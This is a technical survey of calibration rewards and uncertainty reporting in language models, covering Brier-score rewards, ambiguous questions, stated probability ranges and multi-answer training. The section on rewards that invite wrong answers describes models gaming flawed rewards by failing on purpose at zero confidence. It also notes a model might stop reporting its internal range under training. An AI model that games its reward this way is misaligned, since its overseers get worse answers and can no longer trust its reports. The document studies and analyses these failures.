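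I think this reply is right about questioning a finished model. If the model has a range and follows the worst-case rule, the scores should elicit both ends. But further training on the same scores would tend to undo this. If such coins land heads half the time, the average lower-Brier penalty is 0.8125 for reporting 0.25 and 0.75 for reporting 0.5, so reinforcement learning on average reward favours abandoning the worst-case rule. The model might keep its range internally but stop reporting it, in which case a different question could still elicit it.

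An experiment could separate these possibilities. Before any training on the scores, the experimenter would describe one coin to the model as fair after ten thousand test flips and another as having a chance of heads between 25% and 75%, then announce each score in turn. A model that averages would probably report 0.5 every time, while a worst-case model would report 0.25 and 0.75 for the second coin only.

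The experiment would then train the model on single flips, with the announced scores as penalties. 80% of the vaguely described coins would have a 75% chance of heads and the rest a 25% chance, so they would land heads 65% of the time overall. If average reward governs the reports, both ends of the reported range should move to 0.65. If they stay at 0.25 and 0.75, the model is behaving like the believer described in the theorems, and the objection to training with these scores is much weaker. Testing the model on coins with new bounds, such as 10% to 40%, would show whether it had learned a frequency for one description or changed its decision rule.

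A second experiment could use worst-group training twice, once with the true source labels and once with the labels shuffled. If the model gives a range with the true labels but a single value with the shuffled ones, the width of the range comes from how the trainer grouped the data.

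## What calibration rewards in reinforcement learning do to ambiguous questions

Damani and colleagues call their calibration reward, correctness minus the Brier score of the stated confidence, RLCR (for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). For an answer with a chance p of being right and a stated confidence of q, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is therefore highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward for correctness alone averages p whatever confidence the model states, so a model that is right 60% of the time loses no reward by claiming 100% confidence.

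### Calibration on questions with one right answer

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess. The grader accepted only an exact match with the answer key.

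They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
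| Correctness only, with a separate classifier to supply the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar datasets, training on correctness alone left the model worse calibrated than it was before training. Compared with that method, RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than half of it on the unfamiliar datasets, while its accuracy on HotpotQA was less than a percentage point lower.

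The researchers also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%). A separate classifier matched RLCR on mathematics. On other subjects, the mathematics-trained models had calibration errors of 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 without it.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-trained model RLCR's instructions to analyse what might be wrong with its answer, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. These results are good for questions with one right answer, but an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

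### Tbilisi at 55%

Suppose a model that knows both capitals is asked the earlier question about the capital of Georgia. In its training data, the answer key for questions like this one goes by the country 55% of the time and by the US state 45%, and nothing in the question shows which.

The expected reward is 0.55² = 0.3025 for answering "Tbilisi" with 55% confidence and 0.45² = 0.2025 for answering "Atlanta" with 45% confidence. The model should therefore answer "Tbilisi" every time. If it gave each city as often as that city appears in the answer key, with the same confidence levels, its expected reward would be 0.2575.

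| Situation | Best answer | Best confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, and the key holds one of them | Tbilisi | 55% | 0.3025 |
| Two readings, and the key accepts both capitals | Either city | 100% | 1 |
| A clear question whose answer the model half remembers | The likelier candidate | 55% | 0.3025 |
| "Name a prime number below ten", and the key lists one of the four at random | Any of the four | 25% | 0.0625 |

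A reader who sees 55% confidence can't tell whether the question is ambiguous or the question is clear and the model is unsure of the answer. If the answer key for "What is the capital of Georgia?" accepts both Atlanta and Tbilisi, the model can truthfully report 100% for Tbilisi, and its report no longer shows the ambiguity. Someone who meant the US state then gets the wrong city at 100% confidence.

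Tbilisi has the same advantage over Atlanta with or without the calibration term, so that term isn't what makes the model drop Atlanta. Under a correctness-only reward, the expected reward is 0.55 for Tbilisi, the answer under the more common reading, and 0.45 for Atlanta, a difference of 0.10. Under RLCR, the expected rewards are 0.3025 and 0.2025, which also differ by 0.10, because a² − b² equals a − b whenever a and b add up to 1.

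The model could also answer "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the state". An exact-match grader marks that wrong, so the model scores at most 0, which it gets by stating a confidence of 0. A more lenient grader, such as another language model, might mark the answer right, and the model could then score close to 1. But if the same grader also accepted "Canberra or Sydney" for the capital of Australia, the model would learn to list its guesses whenever it was unsure. Whether the model learns to report ambiguity in its answer depends on the grader, and changing the scoring rule wouldn't help.

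### Confidence in the grader's verdict

The 55% estimates how often the grader will mark "Tbilisi" right. It matches the chance that Tbilisi answers the person's question only if the answer key uses each reading as often as the people asking mean it. If another dataset's key used the country reading 80% of the time, a model trained on it should report 80%, although the question is no clearer.

The wording of an answer can have the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) points out that a typical rule-based grader accepts one form of an answer and gives no credit for others that mean the same thing. If a grader rejects a fifth of correct answers because of their wording, a model that is certain of its facts should report 80% confidence. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, partly to avoid such errors.

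*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ambiguous questions by training on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many right answers. It had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write its answers, then held them fixed and trained only the confidence in each one, using log loss. Calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.08, while accuracy stayed at about 25%. On TriviaQA, whose questions have one answer, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02.

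The grader marked an answer right if it shared enough words with any entry on the accepted list. A confidence of 70% therefore means a 70% chance that the answer matches an entry. If the list contained both Tbilisi and Atlanta, the model should be highly confident in each, but a reader still wouldn't learn that they answer different interpretations of the question.

### Rewards that invite wrong answers

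Bani-Harouni and colleagues had a good reason to hold the answers fixed. A model that controls both its answer and its confidence can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. If it instead gives an answer with a chance p of being right and reports p, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.2475 for Tbilisi at 55%. Log loss has the same flaw, with an expected penalty of 0.688 for Tbilisi and 0 for a deliberate error.

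*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, gives a simple test for whether a reward that is proper for confidence can favor deliberate mistakes. The test compares what right and wrong answers earn when the stated confidence is close to 0. If the wrong answer earns more, the model will sometimes do better by failing on purpose. Otherwise, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

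Under the Brier score alone, a right answer at zero confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the Brier score fails the test. Under RLCR both score 0, so RLCR just passes. It would fail if the Brier term had more weight than the correctness term. Damani and colleagues had proved a similar condition, which rules out adding log loss to a correctness reward of any fixed size, because log loss has no upper limit.

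Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with several of these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which they randomly removed two paragraphs per question.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
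| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone, or log loss alone | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

The flawed rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The damage also varied between datasets. When the reward was correctness minus log loss, accuracy fell to almost nothing on one set of mathematics problems but by only a few points on another.

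Ambiguity can cause the same behaviour in a model that knows every relevant fact. If the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier score, an honest answer with probability p of being marked correct has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. Suppose a question has three readings, which the answer key uses 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The best honest answer then earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberate error earns 0. Under RLCR, the best answer earns 0.16. If the reward is correctness minus log loss, an honest answer has a positive expected reward only when p is above about 0.65, so even "Tbilisi", with a 55% chance of being marked correct, earns less than nonsense.

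Limiting how low or high the confidence can go prevents deliberate errors if the correctness reward is large enough. Tan and colleagues found no sign of such errors when they reduced the weight on log loss to about 0.19. According to their theory, that weight is safe for confidences above about half a percent.

Their theory assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. They leave open what a model should do when the question doesn't contain enough information. It could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with a confidence near 0. Similarly, if a model is asked for the capital of Georgia and replies "Which Georgia?", its confidence should be 100% if that reply counts as correct and 0% if it doesn't. A proper scoring rule can't settle this, because someone has to decide first what counts as correct.

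### Thresholds for saying "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating explicitly how "I don't know" is scored. When a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way, which also gives no credit for asking what the question means.

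"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Suppose "Tbilisi" has a 0.55 chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer scores −1, so "Tbilisi" has an expected score of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and the model should say it. At 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, so the expected score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80 and the model should abstain.

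The RLCR reward is the average score on such tests when the threshold t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds likelier than high ones. A confidence of q means answering whenever t is below q. Averaged over the draw, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one loses q². Tan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which different weights on the thresholds give different proper rewards.

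Answering only above a confidence threshold and stating a confidence both depend on the model's chance of being right, and neither shows why that chance is low. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Georgia may know the capitals of both the US state and the country, but not which one the question means.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is using the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave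 them the probability that their answer was right.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites a later study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that always abstained. Training has helped only partly. In one experiment Moon describes, a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them, while models trained on one penalty each did better.

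### A second confidence for the reasoning

A model could distinguish ambiguity from ignorance by reporting one confidence for its answer and another for its reasoning. Asked for the capital of Georgia, it might report 55% for its answer and 100% for its reasoning, since it made no mistake about Atlanta or Tbilisi. For a half-remembered fact, it would report low confidence in both.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) do ask for both numbers, but their aim is to stop models from being confident in answers that came from bad reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward, then subtract a penalty for the squared gap between the two confidences if the answer is right, or for the square of the reasoning confidence if the answer is wrong.

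Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics with the new reward, then tested on six datasets of other kinds. Its calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.20 when trained with RLCR and 0.50 when rewarded for correctness alone. Accuracy was 47.3% with the new reward, 46.0% with RLCR and 47.6% with correctness alone, so the new reward also recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost.

On an ambiguous question, though, the penalties discourage the model from reporting the useful pair of numbers, 55% for its answer and 100% for its reasoning. If both penalties have a weight of 1, that pair adds 0.2025 to the loss when the key follows the country and 1 when it follows the state, or about 0.56 on average. The model does best by reporting 44% for its answer and 24% for its reasoning, although its reasoning was flawless and its answer is right 55% of the time. Because the combined reward pulls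 the answer's confidence down, it is not a proper score for that confidence.

This downward pull probably doesn't explain the better calibration. Lee and Lee also trained a version with only the penalty for wrong answers. Under that reward, the best confidence in the answer is still exactly p, and the model's calibration error was 0.15. More likely, learning to doubt reasoning that led to wrong answers also lowers the model's confidence in those answers.

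### Training a model to list several answers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing alternatives with Multi-Answer RL, in which a model reasons once and then gives several different answers. The basic reward is the number of answers that match the answer key. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the average Brier score is subtracted from the reward.

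Suppose a model must give two answers when asked for the capital of Georgia, and the answer key contains only one city. Listing Tbilisi at 55% and Atlanta at 45% always includes the right city, so it earns 1 minus an average Brier score of 0.2475, or 0.7525. Listing Tbilisi at 55% and a wrong answer at 0% earns only 0.426 on average, so the model should list both capitals. If the key accepts both, the model should list each at 100%.

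Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the input is a patient's symptoms and history, and the answer key lists a set of plausible diagnoses. In the modified HotpotQA, each question has one right answer, but the relevant paragraphs may be missing. In MBPP, the model writes short programs, and different programs can solve the same task. The table compares this training with ordinary RLCR, where the trained model is either sampled three times or prompted for three answers at once.

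| Task | Method | Accepted answers per set of three | First answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | RLCR, sampled three times | 0.65 | 55% |
| Diagnosis | RLCR, asked for three answers | 0.49 | 32% |
| Diagnosis | Multi-answer training | 0.77 | 43% |
| Missing paragraphs | RLCR, sampled three times | 0.22 | 17% |
| Missing paragraphs | RLCR, asked for three answers | 0.23 | 17% |
| Missing paragraphs | Multi-answer training | 0.27 | 19% |
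| Programs | RLCR, sampled three times | 0.89 | 27% |
| Programs | RLCR, asked for three answers | 0.92 | 35% |
| Programs | Multi-answer training | 1.38 | 48% |

Multi-answer training produced more accepted answers on every task. For diagnosis, it used 510 tokens per set of answers, compared with 1,378 for three separate samples. Asking an ordinary RLCR model for a list was less effective than multi-answer training, and for diagnosis it did worse than sampling the model three times.

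The first diagnosis in the model's list matched the answer key 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Without confidences, the figure fell from 50% to 42%. The reward counts an accepted answer equally wherever it comes in the list, so it doesn't train the model to put the best one first. That may not explain the whole drop, because Puri and colleagues found that the model usually does start with the answer it favours most. The single-answer model would be better for a doctor who reads only the first diagnosis, though the list would be more useful for deciding what else to test for.

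Single-answer training seems to narrow the range of answers a model gives. Puri and colleagues drew thirty diagnoses per patient from a model trained only on correctness, and thirty more from a multi-answer model as ten lists of three. The first model gave about four different diagnoses and the second about eight. The second model's lists also contained more accepted diagnoses, so the extra variety wasn't only random error.

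A model that lists several answers can still report misleading confidences. On the questions with missing paragraphs, the list included the right answer less than 30% of the time, but the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%. Its calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model would have scored better by leaving most of the probability unassigned, but it did not learn to do this in training. For diagnosis, where the answer key accepts several answers, the error was only 0.01.

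When the options are known in advance, a model can keep probability on several answers while giving only one. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that samples one option. Its reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not, minus the probability the model gave that option. On average, training on this reward follows the gradient of the Brier score for the whole distribution. Suppose Tbilisi is the right answer 55% of the time and Atlanta 45%. If the model gives Tbilisi 80% and Atlanta 20%, the average reward is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25 for Tbilisi and 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 for Atlanta, so training moves probability to Atlanta. Once the model gives them 55% and 45%, both average rewards are 0 and training no longer shifts the probabilities on average. In three training runs, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary supervised training, and calibration error was lower each time.

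*Narrow Decision Models* also allows the answer key to be a set of accepted options or a distribution over them. With a set containing both cities, either answer counts as right, while a distribution of 55% and 45% trains the model to report those probabilities. Both approaches require someone to notice before training begins that the question has two readings.

### Overconfidence, lost alternatives and false precision

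These rewards fix different faults. The table shows what each kind of training favours when the key for the Georgia question holds one city.

| Training | Report | Overconfident? | Mentions Atlanta? | Shows that the question has two readings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Tbilisi, with nothing to discourage 100% | Often | No | No |
| RLCR | Tbilisi, 55% | No | No | No |
| Multi-answer with confidences | Tbilisi, 55%; Atlanta, 45% | No | Yes | No |

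Even the list doesn't show whether the probabilities are split because the question is ambiguous or because the model is unsure of the answer. A model that half remembers the capital of Australia could answer "Canberra, 55%; Sydney, 45%" and receive the same reward. The person asking can settle the Georgia question by saying which Georgia she meant, but she has to look up the capital of Australia.

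False precision is also a problem, because the evidence may not support a figure as exact as 55%. The model has learned how often the answer key follows each reading, but it may have little information about the person now asking. If she could come from anywhere, the chance that she means the country might be anything from 30% to 80%. Yet 55% would still be perfectly calibrated on a test set built like the training data.

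The reward also discourages variation in a model's confidence, which might have revealed the range. Suppose a model gives an answer 25% confidence on some attempts and 75% on others, and such answers are right half the time. Saying 50% every time would raise its expected reward by 0.0625, the square of 0.25. When Damani and colleagues had their HotpotQA-trained model analyse the same answer several times, its confidence usually changed little. A steady number is useful if the model has good evidence for it, but readers can't take the steadiness as a sign of such evidence.

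The model could still explain the ambiguity in words. The longer RLCR prompt calls for a written analysis before the confidence score and mentions ambiguities in the question as one possible source of doubt. But the reward never scores that analysis directly, so training encourages the model to mention two readings only if doing so helps it predict the grader's verdict, and the model can become well calibrated without learning to explain its uncertainty. On mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that the analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. The analyses improved when they first trained the model on 500 examples written by a stronger model.

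### Rewarding a question back

None of the calibration experiments described here used questions for which people had labelled each reading and its answer. The closest examples are the questions with many right answers, the patient cases with several plausible diagnoses, and the questions with missing paragraphs. CommonsenseQA, which Damani and colleagues included to test ambiguous reasoning, is multiple choice with one right option per question. The models they trained had nine billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might behave differently.

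A fairly simple change to the reward should separate ambiguity from ignorance. The model may ask one question before it answers, which reduces its reward by 0.1, and a simulated user replies with the reading that the answer key uses. If the model asks which Georgia is meant, it can then name the capital with certainty and receive 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with an expected 0.3025 for immediately answering "Tbilisi, 55%". If it only half-remembers a fact, such as the capital of Australia, the user can only confirm the obvious reading, so asking lowers the expected reward from 0.3025 to 0.2025. The model should therefore ask about Georgia but answer immediately about Australia.

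To test this, an experimenter could pair each ambiguous question with a clear one that the model gets right equally often. She would train one copy of the model with ordinary RLCR and another with the option to ask for clarification, then test both on new pairs. The RLCR copy should report the same confidence for both questions in a pair, while the other copy should ask mainly about the ambiguous one. If it asks equally often about both, it has learned to ask whenever its confidence is low. She should also vary how often the answer key follows each reading. A model that has learned to recognise ambiguity should still ask when the split is 80 to 20, where asking earns 0.9 and answering immediately earns 0.64.

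## Whether the ranges language models state track what they do not know

A score for ranges is useful only if the model has an underlying range to report. Current language models will give two numbers when asked for the lowest and highest defensible probability. Those numbers may reflect how much evidence the model has, or they may just resemble the ranges people tend to write when answering such questions.

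### Asking for prices, ranges and possibilities

Yang and colleagues tried four ways of asking. Each starts from a list of candidate answers to a question.

- Betting prices: the model gives the most it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if an answer is correct. The prices must add up to $1, and the prompt tells the model to allow for different readings of the question.
- Lower and upper probabilities: for each answer, the model gives the smallest probability it finds plausible and the largest it finds defensible. The lower ones can't add up to more than 1.
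- An ensemble: several models, or several runs of one model, each give a single probability for each answer. The lowest and highest form the range.
- Possibility: the model rates how plausible each answer is from 0 to 1, including "some other answer". The ratings needn't add up to anything, so two answers can both be fully plausible.

The prices form one ordinary distribution, and its spread measures first-order uncertainty (about which answer is right). The other three prompts are meant to measure second-order uncertainty (about the probabilities themselves). If the prices or the lower probabilities don't satisfy their rule, a program repeats the prompt until they do.

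The width of a single answer's range is its upper probability minus its lower probability. For a whole question, Yang and colleagues want the width of the widest range for any group of answers, but this takes too long to compute when there are many answers, so they use 1 minus the sum of all the lower probabilities. A group's probability is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers in it, and at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers outside it. These limits differ by 1 minus the sum of all the lower probabilities, so no group's range can be wider than that.

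Suppose a model has learned that people who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the country half the time and the US state half the time. Its lower probabilities for Tbilisi and Atlanta are both 0.5, and the width is 0. If it has learned nothing about how often people mean each, both lower probabilities are 0 and the width is 1. With more than two answers, the formula can overstate the width. If three models each give probability 0 to a different one of three answers and 0.5 to each of the other two, every lower probability is 0 and the formula gives 1, though no answer or pair of answers has a range wider than 0.5.

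For possibility ratings, the width is the second-highest rating divided by the highest. This measures ignorance less well, because a model that rates both Tbilisi and Atlanta as fully plausible gets a width of 1 whether or not it knows how often people mean each.

### Adding noise and adding examples

Yang and colleagues tested the prompts on a puzzle in which they controlled both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5-mini had to work out a code from examples of coded words. The code moved each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. It also put some letters in lower case at random. More examples cannot remove that noise, so adding noise should raise first-order uncertainty without changing the width. Adding examples should reduce the width.

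With 80 examples in the prompt, the researchers raised the share of lower-case letters from 0 to 50%. The uncertainty in the betting prices and in an ordinary stated confidence rose roughly in proportion. The widths from stated ranges and ensembles hardly changed, and the possibility measure changed somewhat. They then fixed the noise at 25% and raised the number of examples from 0 to 80. The stated range narrowed closely in step with the model's errors, unlike the ordinary confidence.

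A model that always gave the range [0.1, 0.9] would pass the noise test, so the second result matters more. It shows that the width changes in the right direction, but not that its size is right. In the ensemble version, errors fell from about 50% to 10% while the width stayed between roughly 0.5 and 0.65.

The ranges could also narrow simply because the prompt contains more examples. People usually give narrower ranges when they have more data, and the model could be copying that habit. Repeating one example eighty times would test this, because the model would still make many errors and a well-calibrated range should stay wide.

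Yang and colleagues could also have used the puzzle to check the width of the ranges, because the noise determines the true probabilities. If a quarter of letters are changed to lower case, a four-letter answer stays entirely in capitals with probability 0.75⁴, or 0.316. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano for probabilities of this kind and took the lowest and highest as a range. They report that the range's width was a much better guide to correctness than the three models' average, but they do not report how often the range contained the true probability.

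### Stated ranges on real questions

The next tests used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on samples of 200 questions. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, while MAQA and AmbigQA contain open questions, some with several right answers. The table covers only questions with one right answer. It reports AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

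| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Stated range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Five runs of one model | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Possibility | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |
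| Sampled answers to clarified questions | 0.779 | 0.653 | 0.584 | 0.635 | 0.655 | 0.550 |

Asking Gemini for a range instead of one number improved the score by four or five points. For GPT-5 the difference was about a point or less, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Each of these questions has one right answer, so the width of the range may only indicate that the answer could be wrong, as an ordinary confidence level does.

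The betting prices were best at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones. This weakens the case for ranges, because each price is a single number, though the price prompt also mentioned alternative readings and the range prompt did not, which may have helped. Asking the model directly for the probability that a question was ambiguous worked less well on MAQA. Yang and colleagues predicted errors on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions by multiplying the uncertainty in the prices by the width of the range, which worked better than the other methods they tried.

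Yang and colleagues also compared the answer each model chose with the probabilities it stated. On AmbigQA, models most often chose the answer with the highest lower probability, as the worst-case rule recommends. This is mildly encouraging for scores that assume a worst-case forecaster. The answer with the highest upper probability in the same stated ranges matched the models' choices less often. But the most probable answer usually has the highest lower probability anyway, and the other two rules in the comparison used numbers from different prompts.

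### Five fine-tuned copies of one model

A developer can also build a range without asking the model for one. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train five LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapters differ in size and learning rate, and each learns from its own resampled version of the same data. An answer's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability the adapters give it.

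The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every other answer. If Paris has the range [0.55, 0.8] and Lyon has [0.1, 0.3], the system answers Paris. If Paris has [0.35, 0.8] and Lyon has [0.1, 0.6], it lists both.

Manchingal and colleagues tried this on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and were right in 89–98% of those cases. The researchers also sorted the answers into 30 groups by confidence, and the observed accuracy fell inside the stated range in 24 of them. Few other studies check the size of a range. When the researchers replaced the passage for a set of open questions with a wrong one, the models committed to an answer on 4–8% of the questions, down from 31–48%.

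It is less clear whether disagreement among the adapters caused this drop. The search generates only some of the possible answers, and the method adds the total probability of the rest to every answer's upper limit. Manchingal and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to this addition. But when a question has many good answers, an adapter spreads its probability widely, which can leave more of it on answers the search didn't generate. The range can therefore widen even when all five adapters agree perfectly.

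Their score for detecting errors has a similar problem, since it is 1 minus the chosen answer's lowest probability. Five adapters that all give that answer a probability of 0.5 get the same score as five whose probabilities run from 0.5 to 1. The score still works well as a warning. With Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA questions, it detected the wrong passages with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.72 for a standard measure of disagreement among the same adapters. For the model's own errors on intact passages, it had almost no advantage over the spread of the adapters' average prediction (0.850 against 0.847). So the evidence that the system holds back at the right times is much better than the evidence that its ranges measure ignorance.

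Disagreement also fails to reveal gaps in knowledge that the copies share. Networks trained on single flips of many coins with unknown biases all learn to output 0.5, and Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the underlying model can survive in every adapter. In their tests, the Gemma system committed on 97% of harmful requests, always to a refusal, but on only 38% of ordinary ones, because safety training, not evidence, had made the adapters unanimous. The width of a range also depends on the number of adapters, since adding one can widen the range but never narrow it.

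A model's stated range could in principle reflect ignorance that models share. For example, if a model has information that nobody has tested a certain coin, it can give a range of [0, 1] for heads even though every copy of it would forecast 0.5. To test this, one could collect questions on which many models agree on a probability near 0.5, some with known odds and some without, and check whether the stated ranges are wider when the odds are unknown.

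In some tasks, such as story writing, a wide set of distributions is not a sign of ignorance, because a writer can know many ways to continue the same story. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) builds credal sets from stories that four models wrote for 500 prompts, and compares them with ten human continuations of each prompt. The best model scored only 0.434 for matching the human variation.

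### Standard measures on ambiguous questions

Many measures of a model's uncertainty are based on how much its answers vary, whether several models disagree, or what its hidden states contain, rather than on a number the model states. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested such measures on questions with several right answers.

The reference distribution for each question comes from how often statements in Wikipedia support each answer. For "the name of one princess in *Frozen*", 188 statements supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. A model's ignorance is the divergence between the reference distribution and the model's own, which is the extra log loss the model would incur if answers followed the reference. The table shows how well three measures ranked questions by Gemma 3 12B's ignorance, with guessing scoring 0.5.

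| Measure | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Ambiguous wording (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the meaning of sampled answers | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

A model that spreads its probability over several answers must be partly wrong if the question has only one right answer, but may be exactly right if it has several. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two answers. Its divergence from the true distribution is 0 if the true split is even and ln 2, or 0.69, if only one answer is right. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only that distribution can distinguish them. Disagreement between models can also mislead, because two models that are each certain of a different answer disagree completely,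 yet their average matches an even split.

The reference distributions deserve some suspicion. A model that names Elsa and Anna equally often gets a divergence of about 0.06, although it knows both princesses. Part of what Tomov and colleagues count as ignorance is therefore failure to match how often people write about each answer. They got similar distributions from other collections of text, so the counts are stable, but that doesn't answer this objection. Still, small mismatches like the one for Elsa and Anna can't explain a drop from 0.91 to 0.55. Using the same references, Yang and colleagues found that stated ranges followed the divergence more closely than an ordinary stated confidence did.

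Ambiguous wording can also make a model look too sure. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently, so the usual uncertainty measures are lower for ambiguous questions than for those the model answers wrongly. In some models, stated confidence reflects the ambiguity better than these measures do.

One way to detect ambiguity is to generate several clarified versions of a question and compare the model's answers to them. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison can fail when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If a model can recall only Tbilisi as a capital of Georgia, it may give that answer for both the country and the US state, which hides the ambiguity. If it can recall neither capital, it may guess differently for two wordings of the same reading,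 which makes that reading look ambiguous when it isn't. The paper's method instead counts the distinct readings without generating answers. It detects ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.633 on three datasets, against 0.609 for the best method that compares answers.

Both figures are low, though earlier attempts did worse. In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues describe earlier prompting methods as largely equivalent to random guessing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that even combinations of standard uncertainty measures don't separate ambiguity from ignorance, but that adding an ambiguity classifier helps predict errors. It seems better to have a model list the possible readings of a question separately than to rely on one range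 to convey them.

### Whether there is a confidence to report

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that these methods may not track a language model's degrees of belief, even if it has them. They think it plausible that models have such beliefs, but find the evidence inconclusive.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If she asks for a percentage, the model samples its reply from a distribution, so "75%" is only one of the figures it might have given. If she asks the question a hundred times and counts the answers, the count depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely words. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 will do so 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. If she reads the probability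 of the word "yes" directly, she must decide how to count "sure" and "probably", and rewording the question may change the result.

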